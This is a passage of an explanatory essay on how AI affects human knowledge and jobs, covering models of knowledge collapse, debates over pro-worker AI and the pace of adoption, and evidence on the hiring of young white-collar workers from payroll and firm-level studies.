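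Welfare rises at first because AI saves effort while general knowledge is still plentiful. It falls later for two reasons. Once AI advice is good, further improvements help less and less, so improving it from 1.5 to 2 raises the chance of getting one's own case right by only three points. And when general knowledge is scarce, each further loss does more damage than the last. Each person in the model is still right to take the advice, given what everyone else does.

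In the third row, people make slightly worse decisions than they would without AI, but their welfare is higher because the effort they save outweighs the accuracy they lose.

Other models reach similar results through different mechanisms. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), better AI assistance can lower welfare because people spend more of their time in a low-skill state. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people's ability to adapt collapses once AI use passes a critical intensity, but the immediate effect reverses if AI leads people to explore more instead of less. Their agreement only weakly supports the conclusion, since both results depend on AI reducing the activity that builds ability.

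### Sharing knowledge, and letting machines add to it

If people pool what they learn more effectively, for example through open repositories or professional networks, everyone gains because the same effort produces more general knowledge, which makes further effort more worthwhile. In the illustration, a community ten times as large could use AI with an accuracy of up to 2.3 before its knowledge collapsed, compared with 1.6 for the original community. The increase is modest for so much more sharing. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, for very large communities, the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the community's size.

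AI can also help pool knowledge, but one finding is that general knowledge still disappears as AI advice becomes very accurate, unless pooling improves fast enough along with it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improved learning, but replacing them with a single global system made people worse informed about at least one thing. So a chatbot that everyone uses is not necessarily a good substitute for many separate forums.

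In their main model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that only people add to general knowledge. In an extension, they let AI add some too, through synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate without human learning. They expect this to work best where a computer can check the result, as in games and formal proofs. In the extended model, general knowledge never falls to zero, but it still declines as AI advice improves.

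Their result for this case concerns the stock of knowledge, not welfare, and the difference matters a great deal in the illustration. Suppose machines add 1 unit of general knowledge per period, a fifth of what people used to add. Even if people stop learning, the stock settles at 2.7. With AI advice of accuracy 2, people then get both facts right about 82 percent of the time, as often as before AI but with no effort. Welfare is at least 0.82, which turns the worst row of the table into the best.

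### Making AI less accurate on purpose

If welfare peaks at a moderate level of accuracy, a government could try to hold AI there. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add random noise to AI recommendations, a policy they call garbling. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, calls the moderate level a "sweet spot". A community that has lost too much knowledge would need the regulator to first block AI recommendations altogether so that people start learning again, then allow them up to a permanent cap once the community has built up enough general knowledge.

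The ban in the first stage appears harmless because Acemoglu and colleagues measure welfare as an average over an endless future, which a ban of any finite length doesn't change. A patient who would have received better advice during the ban might object, as might one who later receives deliberately blurred advice about a dose of medicine.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) raise the practical problems with capping AI accuracy. No company wants to make its own product worse, and one that did would lose customers to those that didn't. Countries would have to coordinate, but those that lead in AI have little reason to agree. Accuracy is also hard to write into law because it has many dimensions. The regulator would need to know roughly what level of accuracy gives the best outcome. In the illustration, an accuracy of 1 gives close to the best possible outcome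 and an accuracy of 2 gives the worst, so a cap set at the wrong level could do nothing or lose most of the benefit.

Kallel and El Louadi think narrower rules are more realistic, since some professions already limit how people may give advice. They would rather focus on sharing and validating human knowledge, which doesn't require anyone to sabotage a product and which a country can start alone.

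### What happened to Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Programmers have long posted problems on Stack Overflow, a website where others answer them in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They measured the fall against similar sites and against regions that had restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general loss of interest in such sites is a less likely explanation. Activity has continued to decline since. Acemoglu and colleagues report a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write fewer articles on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

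This is good evidence for one premise of the model, that people who can get a private answer from AI contribute less in public. It is not yet evidence that general knowledge is shrinking. The old answers are still on Stack Overflow, and if they already covered most of the missing questions, little has been lost. The loss matters more for new software, where nobody has written the answer yet.

The reasoning may also have moved elsewhere. Programmers still solve problems in private chats and company wikis, and Kallel and El Louadi note that counting public posts can't show whether knowledge has disappeared or moved out of sight. For anyone without access to a company's wiki, the effect is much the same. People may also put the time they save into harder problems and publish what they find. Kallel and El Louadi say the mechanism would fail if people did this systematically.

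They also propose testing whether AI recommendations eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. That would test a broader version of the theory, because in the basic model the AI's accuracy never changes. Its advice becomes useless only because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it.

### Grandmothers, bundled advice and old alarms

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same. Each generation lives for one period, and people learn only to help with their own case. Real societies include older people who have spent decades building up knowledge and want to pass it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers in hunter-gatherer societies, who keep working for the benefit of the young long after they stop having children. Better AI advice does not reduce their reason to teach. Mathematically, they have the same effect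 as synthetic data, because they keep adding to general knowledge even when everyone else has stopped, so it can't fall to zero.

This seems right about the present, but it may only postpone the problem. Today's novices will be the grandmothers of 2060, and if they don't learn, they will have less to pass on. Ide's model does include successive generations, and automating entry-level work can still lower growth in it. Robbins's argument requires a group of experts whose numbers don't depend on how much juniors learn. Mandatory training could provide one, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that professional standards in medicine make a collapse less likely. Robbins also suggests paying senior practitioners to audit what AI systems tell people and to update standards based on the errors they find.

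The assumption that advice is worthless without general knowledge is also open to doubt. A person who asks AI how to invest her savings doesn't need to know how bonds work if the AI has taken that into account, and in practice AI supplies general knowledge and specific advice together. But somebody or something still has to produce the general knowledge, because diseases and financial markets change. The remaining question is who will keep the AI up to date.

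Kallel and El Louadi think AI will create some general knowledge itself. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as having added to what all biologists know. They call the assumption that AI creates no general knowledge the weakest in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, although Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in their extension on synthetic data. AI could also help people share more of what they learn. If a doctor can write up an unusual case in ten minutes instead of a weekend, she may publish more of what she learns even if she learns somewhat less. People may also develop new skills in working with AI that the model cannot account for.

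Similar worries go back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates warns that writing will make learners forgetful. He was too pessimistic, and Kallel and El Louadi argue that a long run of such mistakes should make people more skeptical of the next warning. But they accept that AI differs from writing in a relevant way, because it can do the reasoning that books only record.

Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the model understates the danger. Companies already earn a great deal by predicting what individual customers will do, and very little by checking claims or adding to common knowledge. He expects AI to widen that gap, and wants public institutions that reward people for verifying claims. He also believes that some skilled trades in Britain have already been through such a collapse. However, he offers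 no measurements and says the causes had little to do with AI.

Much of this depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. The critical value of 4 is high. To reach it, people would have to cut their effort by roughly a third or more if AI made extra effort 10 percent less rewarding. The critical value is higher still if people can learn what they need for their own case without adding much to general knowledge. Doctors and lawyers, who face licensing exams and lawsuits, probably respond less sharply than the critical value requires, while someone asking how to fix a spreadsheet may stop learning altogether. Kallel and El Louadi propose following firms that adopt AI tools at different times and comparing how much their staff contribute to public repositories before and after adoption. They warn that this would capture only the short-run response, and only in public work.

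## The cases for net gains and for small effects

People who predict mass unemployment and people who worry that AI will weaken human judgement both expect AI to soon do much of the thinking that people now do at work. Some economists instead describe a future in which AI helps more people do expert work, improves decisions and spreads good pay more widely. Others accept that AI is powerful but doubt that it will take over this work soon, because firms, courts and habits change slowly.

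### Expert decisions by more workers

Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, argues that computers mainly benefited graduates, despite early hopes that they would help people everywhere. In 2005 Marc Andreessen marvelled that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore had all the information and software needed to apply knowledge. Information did become abundant, but someone still had to turn it into decisions, and the people trained to do that were mostly graduates. Computers made doctors, lawyers and managers more productive, and their pay rose steeply. Computers also took over much of the clerical and factory work that had supported people without degrees, many of whom ended up in low-paid service jobs.

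Autor thinks AI could help nurses and paralegals with solid basic training take some of the decisions that only doctors and lawyers take today. Older software could only follow written rules, while AI learns from examples and can help with judgement in a particular case. Patients and clients would gain too. Over four decades, American health care prices rose by around 200 percent relative to household incomes, and education prices by around 600 percent, partly because scarce experts are expensive to employ.

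Autor's main example, the American nurse practitioner, has little to do with AI. Nurse practitioners are nurses with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, with median pay of $125,900. Electronic records helped them make good decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to the nurses and doctors who, from the early 1960s, set up training and certification and fought the doctors' lobby to change the rules. If he is right, better AI won't spread expert work by itself.

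The workers also need a foundation. Autor imagines replacing his fuse box by following a YouTube video and discovering halfway through that his doesn't match the one shown. An electrician would know what to do next, while Autor would risk a shock or a fire. His argument fits early field experiments in which AI helped novices the most, but it depends on people still getting that foundation, and Yaraghi doubts in the Brookings essays that they will.

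### Which tasks the machine takes over

Whether a worker gains from automation may depend on which part of the job is automated. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson compare two office jobs that both looked set to disappear when computers arrived about 40 years ago.

| Occupation | What computers took over | What people still did | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Filing, basic arithmetic | Difficult reconciliations, problem-solving | up 39% | down 32% |
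| Inventory clerks | Tracking stock, working out prices | Counting and stocking | down 13% | up 175% |

Suppose an office has ten accounting clerks, and only four of them can reconcile a difficult set of accounts. The other six are employed to file. Once software does the filing, the office no longer needs the six, and it has to pay the four well because few people could replace them. In a warehouse, by contrast, pricing the stock used to take training. Once a handheld scanner does it, almost anyone who can count and lift qualifies for the job, so the warehouse can hire more people and pay each less.

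Multiplying the changes in the table shows that accounting clerks' total pay fell by about 5 percent, while inventory clerks' total pay rose by about 140 percent. Inventory clerks were the ones whose work lost its expertise, and they earned less on average, but their total pay rose because there were many more of them.

Two occupations prove little, and online shopping must account for some of the boom in inventory work. Autor and Thompson therefore tracked 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary was in descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Where the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent and employment tended to fall. This held whether the job had gained or lost tasks overall. Losing tasks had a separate effect, lowering pay and employment together. (Vocabulary is an imperfect measure,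 since jargon can spread through a job without making it any harder.)

The same tool can help one worker and hurt another. AI takes over a senior software engineer's dull tasks, such as looking up syntax, and leaves more time for design. But a junior engineer's main expertise was writing working code, which AI now does faster and more cheaply. Autor and Thompson expect this to lower starting pay but perhaps to bring more people into the field. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data don't fit well with more people entering, because employment of young people in AI-exposed work has fallen behind. This may be because juniors have also lost tasks, which would reduce both pay and hiring.

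That reply shows that the framework is hard to refute after the fact, because its two forces can be combined to explain almost any pattern of wages and employment. In a fair test, researchers would label an occupation's tasks as expert or routine before AI takes them over. The framework would fail for AI if pay then fell as much where AI took the routine tasks as where it took the expert ones.

The framework also implies that juniors lose work they used to learn from. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, residencies and simulators to replace that training if experts remain valuable enough. But each firm would still have a reason to train too few people because of the externality in training.

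### AI that makes skill worth more

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want to steer AI towards uses that help workers. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities".

They explain what this rules out with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, who earn a median of $79,000 in the United States. The first guides an untrained person through every repair, so airlines would stop paying for skill. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose rare faults and gives them realistic practice cases. This helps junior mechanics but gives experienced ones more competition. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet, so nobody loses by it. They count only tools like this one, which create new tasks, as unambiguously pro-worker.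 A tool that merely speeds up an existing task, such as an electric cable stripper, could raise pay, or lower it if prices fall faster than output rises.

By this standard even Autor's nurse practitioners are a mixed case, since they compete with doctors. Gans makes a broader version of this objection in *WTF is pro-worker AI*. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a capability tends to make that capability worth less. Schools have the same effect. Literacy paid very well when few people could read and write, but Gans doesn't recall anyone calling universal education bad for workers.

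Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson say that a technology can fail their test and still be good for society. Gans still seems right that "pro-worker" is a poor guide to what would be good for patients or pupils. His point leaves open whether companies build too few tools like those that teach mechanics new work. The three economists think companies do, because automation looks more profitable and AI researchers treat machines that outperform people as the highest goal. They also note, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist, that American corporate tax favours spending on machinery over training. Gans replies that most of their proposed policies have no clear link to a specific market failure, though the link seems fairly direct for the difference in tax treatment.

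Acemoglu, who also co-wrote the model of knowledge collapse, has argued both that AI could make expertise more valuable and that it could destroy a society's general knowledge. These arguments are consistent because they concern different uses of AI. In the model, AI advice makes people try less hard. A tool that sets practice cases would instead help people learn more from the same effort. In the model, it would raise *k* and *m*, the amounts that a unit of effort adds to private and public knowledge, rather than *a*, the accuracy of the advice.

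In practice, one tool can both train mechanics and reduce their effort. The imaginary assistant that sets practice cases also recommends which tests to run on the plane in the hangar, and in the model that kind of advice reduces effort. Some mechanics would use the assistant to train and others to avoid thinking.

### Whether AI will still need the nurse

If AI becomes good enough to guide a nurse through a diagnosis, it may soon be good enough to make the diagnosis on its own. In chess, a person and a computer playing together could briefly beat either one alone, until computers improved so much that the person added nothing. Autor and Thompson raise this case themselves and think customer service may be going the same way.

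Autor and Thompson argue that new kinds of expertise keep appearing. American statistical agencies did not recognise "data scientist" as an occupation until 2018, but by 2024 there were 246,000 data scientists, earning a median of $113,000. Autor and Thompson call the belief that little is left for people to master the "lump of expertise fallacy". But they concede that new expertise usually benefits different people. A radiologist whose skill AI surpasses probably won't become an AI researcher, and the new work may come too late for her. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in recognisable jobs in 2030, but less sure about 2040 or 2050.

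Autor adds that rich countries will run out of workers before jobs, because everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 has already been born and the workforce can't grow much without a big change in immigration. But a shortage of workers raises pay only if employers still need people for the work, and employers short of nurses have an extra reason to buy machines. Autor also doubted in 2024 that robots would soon cope with unpredictable places, citing the failure to deliver self-driving cars. That example is out of date, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

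Autor calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". A bad outcome wouldn't refute it, because he could say that society had used AI badly. Stronger evidence against it would be trials in one profession after another showing that AI alone soon did better than a trained worker using AI. The nurse in his scenario would then have no decisions left to make. A milder warning sign would be if AI made most routine diagnoses while nurse practitioners gained neither responsibilities nor pay.

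### Why adoption could take decades

The patient camp in Tawil's map of the jobs debate expects AI to change work over several decades. Tawil groups the camp's reasons into gaps in capability, reliability and adoption.

Among the reasons to expect small effects, AI's limited capability has held up least well. In March 2026 the best AI system could complete only about 4 percent of a set of freelance projects, each several days' work, to a professional standard, but much stronger models have come out since. Reliability improved more slowly, at least up to the end of 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor found that models became only modestly more consistent and predictable over nearly two years of rapid gains in capability.

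Data, regulation, liability and the slow redesign of work all contribute more to the adoption gap than the models do. Companies' data are often scattered across old systems in incompatible formats. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance limit which tasks AI may perform, and courts have not settled who is liable when it makes a serious mistake. Until a hospital's insurer knows whether the hospital, the doctor or the software company would have to pay if AI missed a tumour, it has good reason to insist that a doctor read every scan. Manufacturers took more than 40 years to redesign their factories around electricity, and Tawil expects offices to adapt slowly to AI too.

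Narayanan and Kapoor named this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. In slides with the same title, Narayanan separates the stages between a discovery and its economic effects. Language models are the invention, and an AI code editor is a product built on them. Early adoption happens when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation happens when software becomes highly personal to each user. Benchmark scores mostly measure the first stage, which is one reason they can rise sharply while little changes in a typical office.

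Narayanan restated the argument at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He now says that it holds unless a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He does expect jobs to change radically, and he says people should build skills that complement AI instead of rushing to get rich before their skills become worthless.

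### Slow effects and small ones

Effects that take decades can still be large, but Daron Acemoglu expects AI's effects to be small over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives his 2024 estimate as a 0.71 percent rise in American productivity over a decade. Such estimates multiply the share of the economy's costs that AI can affect by the average saving. For instance, if tasks that make up 5 percent of all costs become 14 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.7 percent. Both the share and the saving grow as AI learns to do more tasks. Because AI can do far more now than it could in 2024, Acemoglu's estimate is mainly of historical interest.

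Acemoglu hasn't raised his figure, however. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put it at roughly 0.55 percent in June. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints a post in which Acemoglu nonetheless agreed that AI is "potentially very important and transformative" and argued that democratic institutions should therefore decide its direction.

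Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market* gives a much higher forecast, made in July 2026. The bank's economist Joseph Briggs expects productivity to rise 15 percent once firms have fully adopted AI. He also expects AI to displace about 9 percent of American workers, or 15 million people, over ten years, a shock he compares to the late 1990s and early 2000s. A 15 percent gain spread evenly over ten years would add about 1.4 percent a year. Spread over 40 years, as long as the redesign of factories took, it would add 0.35 percent a year, and economists might struggle to detect it in the statistics.

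### Firms that don't have to change

Slow adoption of AI protects existing jobs only if customers stay with slow firms. A law firm founded in 2026 has no old databases to clean up and no staff to retrain, so it can build its work around AI from the start and take clients from firms that can't. Tawil cites an experiment in which early-stage startups randomly chosen to receive training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. This is good evidence that small new firms can adopt AI quickly. They still need licences and insurance, though, and clients with a lot at stake may prefer a firm with a track record.

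theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, a post by a pseudonymous blogger, goes further. On this view the only real disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. If it will, there are no jobs left for humans, and talk of adoption misses the point. Narayanan's reply would be that being able to do a job is different from being trusted and allowed to do it. That seems right for surgery and court cases, where the law can hold things up for years. It helps less with ordinary office work, because AI that can manage projects could also clean up the old databases and redesign the workflows that slow its own adoption.

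Slow organisational change also delays job losses more than it delays the loss of skills. A bank has to reorganise before it can do without its analysts, but an analyst can use a chatbot to write her memos before the bank changes anything. In American surveys, AI use is about twice as common among individuals at work as among businesses, although the surveys count different things. Deskilling could therefore be well under way by the time firms have adapted enough to cut many jobs.

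Narayanan's exception for a discontinuity makes the slow view hard to refute, because its defenders could call any sudden change a discontinuity. A prediction with a date would be a better test. The forecast of "decades" would be wrong if, by 2030, most large hospitals, banks and law firms had handed whole areas of work to AI with nobody checking each result. Acemoglu's estimate is easier to test because it is a number. It would be wrong if AI added more than half a percent to total factor productivity in a single year, although economists would first have to agree on how much of the rise was due to AI.

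## What has happened to employment so far

By the autumn of 2026 the United States had nothing like the mass unemployment Amodei warned of. Employers added only 29,000 jobs in September, but unemployment was 4.2 percent, the same as in June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Most of the evidence of harm concerns young people trying to start careers in office work.

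### The gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from the payroll company ADP to follow full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Employment grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

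Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 percent in the other three. If employment in both started at 100, it ended at 89 in the most exposed groups and 110 in the others, which puts the first 19 percent below the second. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same highly exposed occupations, employment rose by about 10 percent.

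A 19 percent gap can arise even if fewer than 19 percent of these jobs are gone, because young people who choose less exposed occupations lower one number and raise the other. For example, 100 young people might work in exposed occupations and 100 in less exposed ones. If ten would-be programmers become electricians instead, the numbers become 90 and 110, a gap of 18 percent, though all 200 people still have work. This probably explains some of the real gap, but it can't explain all of it, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent while employment in every older age group grew.

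Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would barely show in national statistics. Workers of this age make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 workers in that exposed group comes to at most 1.2 percent of all jobs, and less if some of the young people found other work. The gap is therefore compatible with an analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a research group, which found no link in October 2026 between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment (reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026)). Yale's result is good evidence against a large effect on the whole economy, but weak evidence about 23-year-old programmers, because it would be much the same whether or not AI had kept them out of work.

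### Hiring and layoffs

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. Base pay did not diverge much, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on bonuses or shares.

Employers blamed AI for 87,714 of the job cuts they announced in the first five months of 2026, or 22 percent of the total, according to a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%. The Rest Saw Nothing* (Ellison, 2026). That count could be too high, since blaming AI for a layoff makes the employer look better, and it leaves out graduates whom nobody hired.

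Slow hiring could also produce the gap without any help from AI. American employers have been hiring less and firing less since 2022, which is hard on anyone who doesn't yet have a job. AI-exposed occupations more often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, when many of their contemporaries in warehouses and kitchens have already been working for years. A general hiring freeze would therefore shut out more future accountants than future cooks. But in that case the gap should mostly disappear in occupations that don't require a degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in both. (The younger group is small and its figures jump around.)

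They also looked at what kind of knowledge each occupation needs. Young people's employment grew more slowly where work relies on codified knowledge, and experienced workers' employment grew faster where it relies on tacit knowledge. But their measure of codified knowledge depends heavily on how much formal education a job requires, and the first pattern is no longer statistically significant once they account for the share of graduates in each occupation. The pattern for tacit knowledge remains significant. The data therefore give stronger support to the idea that experience protects workers than to the idea that AI is replacing what graduates learned from textbooks.

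### Interest rates, remote work and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Companies were also ending a pandemic hiring spree and settling into remote work, which may make them less willing to hire beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in young people's employment in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, then adjusted for each of these influences. The table gives the remaining difference in percentage points.

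| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Education | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap. If higher rates were the cause, one would expect the gap to stop growing once they peaked, but it grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. The adjustment is imperfect because it uses estimates of how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020. Those estimates mostly reflect industries that make or build things, such as construction, so they may miss how higher rates affected software companies.

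It is less clear how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found the link, so the disagreement probably comes from the different data.

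The main problem is education, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the difference by at least half. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically significant. Perhaps the pandemic damaged the schooling of people who are now 23, or demand for graduates weakened for some reason other than AI. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at much of what universities teach. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education. Even among occupations in which fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, however, employment fell in the most AI-exposed and grew in the least exposed, which poor teaching at universities can't explain.

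The end of pandemic hiring explains some of the decline but does not seem to explain all of it. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to others between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. By November 2022 they had lost everything they gained in the boom. If the end of the boom were the only cause, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for about another 17 points.

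The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often users ask Claude to do a task for them and how often they ask it to help. In occupations where the share of full automation was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank steadily with age, and there was no similar decline in occupations where people mainly used AI for help. It isn't obvious why interest rates, remote work or bad schooling would particularly affect the occupations whose tasks people hand over to Claude. But companies may already have been cutting the most routine office work, which is also the easiest to hand over.

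The ADP figures may also not represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, they show a 13-point gap between the most and least exposed young workers. A large government survey shows a gap of 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points, but disagree on schools, hospitals and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the discrepancy. Young people may also have moved to new firms outside the ADP sample, which contains few very small businesses.

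In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their own paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring became more sensitive to modelling choices after they improved their data. They don't regard their paper, or any other single study, as definitive, which seems right. The employment gap for young office workers looks real, but AI could plausibly account for anywhere from a small part to most of it.

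### When a firm adopts AI

Instead of comparing occupations by exposure, several researchers have looked at firms that started using AI, and their results appear to contradict each other.

Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, combined an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. They compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industries that reported no AI use, measuring how far each firm later departed from its 2021–2022 growth trend. After two years, adopters had fallen about 6 percent further behind their trend than the other firms, and by late 2025 the gap was about 11 percent.

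The whole effect came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time employees, although larger adopters also shifted from exposed occupations to others. As in the United States, firms hired less but did not lay off more workers, and adoption did not affect wages.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the shortfall, and it could have arisen without AI. Suppose an adopter's employment grew by 6 percent a year in 2021 and 2022, as the economy reopened, while a non-adopter's grew by 2 percent, and that both grew by 2 percent a year from 2023. The non-adopter would stay on its earlier trend, while the adopter would be 7 percent below its own after two years and 11 percent below after three, even though both firms were now growing at the same rate. These invented growth rates produce a shortfall close to the Danish result, and small firms' growth is erratic enough for two good years to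 give a misleading trend. However, adopters' employment was 25 percent below trend in AI-exposed occupations and only 7 percent below in the rest. A firm returning to normal growth would more likely slow its hiring across all occupations, unless its earlier growth had been mostly in office staff.

The Danish data also suggest that studies based on exposure can overstate the effect of firms adopting AI. Industries with more AI-exposed work lost employment, but AI adoption by firms accounted for only about a quarter of that pattern. The rest arose because those industries contained more shrinking firms of every kind, including ones that reported no AI use. Some of these non-users may have lost customers to rivals with AI, while others were presumably struggling for unrelated reasons.

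By contrast, *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found that the American firms spending most on AI added staff faster than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. The study matched 21,559 firms' payments to AI companies, recorded by the payments company Ramp, with online professional profiles of the firms' staff. It counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months. Over the next two years, headcount at the third of adopters that spent most per employee grew 10.2 percent more than at the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount grew 12 percent more. The other two-thirds showed no detectable change. The Financial Times reported the 10.2 percent figure as an increase in white-collar headcount, which Solis (2026), in *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?*, traces to Ramp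 and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs.

Even heavy adopters spent little on AI, an average of $33.67 per employee per month in their first three months, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. At that rate, a company with 100 staff would pay about $40,000 a year for AI and end up with ten extra employees, who might cost it $1 million. Spending may well have risen later, but a more plausible explanation is that these companies had raised money and planned to expand, so they both bought AI and hired more staff. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than firms that never adopted AI. Kharazian and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing them with later adopters, but that doesn't remove it if firms start paying for AI just as they start to expand. In that case, their spending on laptops and office space should jump at the same time. Ramp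 also processes its customers' other payments, so it may be able to check this.

The two studies also cover different kinds of firms. Ramp's customers lean towards technology, while Denmark's official survey covers a much broader range of businesses. The employment gains among Ramp's customers were concentrated in the information sector. A software start-up may use AI to build more products, while an accountancy practice with 30 staff may use it to avoid replacing an employee who leaves. The average effect in one sample would therefore be a poor guide to the effect in the other.

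Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They inferred that a company had adopted AI when it advertised jobs that involved using generative AI, then looked at its foreign subsidiaries. This helps separate the effect of AI from local hiring conditions, because a slump in Polish hiring is unlikely to make a head office in Chicago adopt AI. The subsidiaries' workforces became less junior than those of comparable firms.

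A firm's junior share can fall because it displaces beginners or because it hires more senior staff. A firm with 20 juniors and 60 senior staff has a junior share of 25 percent. That share drops to 20 percent if the firm cuts five juniors, or if it keeps them all and hires 20 more senior people. Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that senior hiring was the main reason for the decline, with some sign that total employment rose slightly. The same pattern could appear without AI changing how people work, if companies that advertise for AI skills are launching new products and need experienced specialists to run them. Either way, a smaller share of the new jobs is going to people who still have to learn the trade.

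### Missing jobs and this year's graduates

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They projected the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to the present and found 31.9 million jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million the trend implied. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. So more than half of the shortfall would exist even if white-collar employment had stayed at its April 2023 level.

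The result depends a lot on the trend. If white-collar employment was going to grow about two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 anyway, perhaps because more people were retiring, there would be no shortfall. The report itself lists higher interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes. The end of a hiring spree should bring employment back down to its old path but not below it. High interest rates could push it below that path, but it should then recover as borrowing gets cheaper. A shortfall that kept growing through several years of lower rates would be harder to explain without AI.

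The report also found that the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely. If the average were 40 percent, for example, the share would be between 37 and 39 percent. Across the broader economy, the share barely changed.

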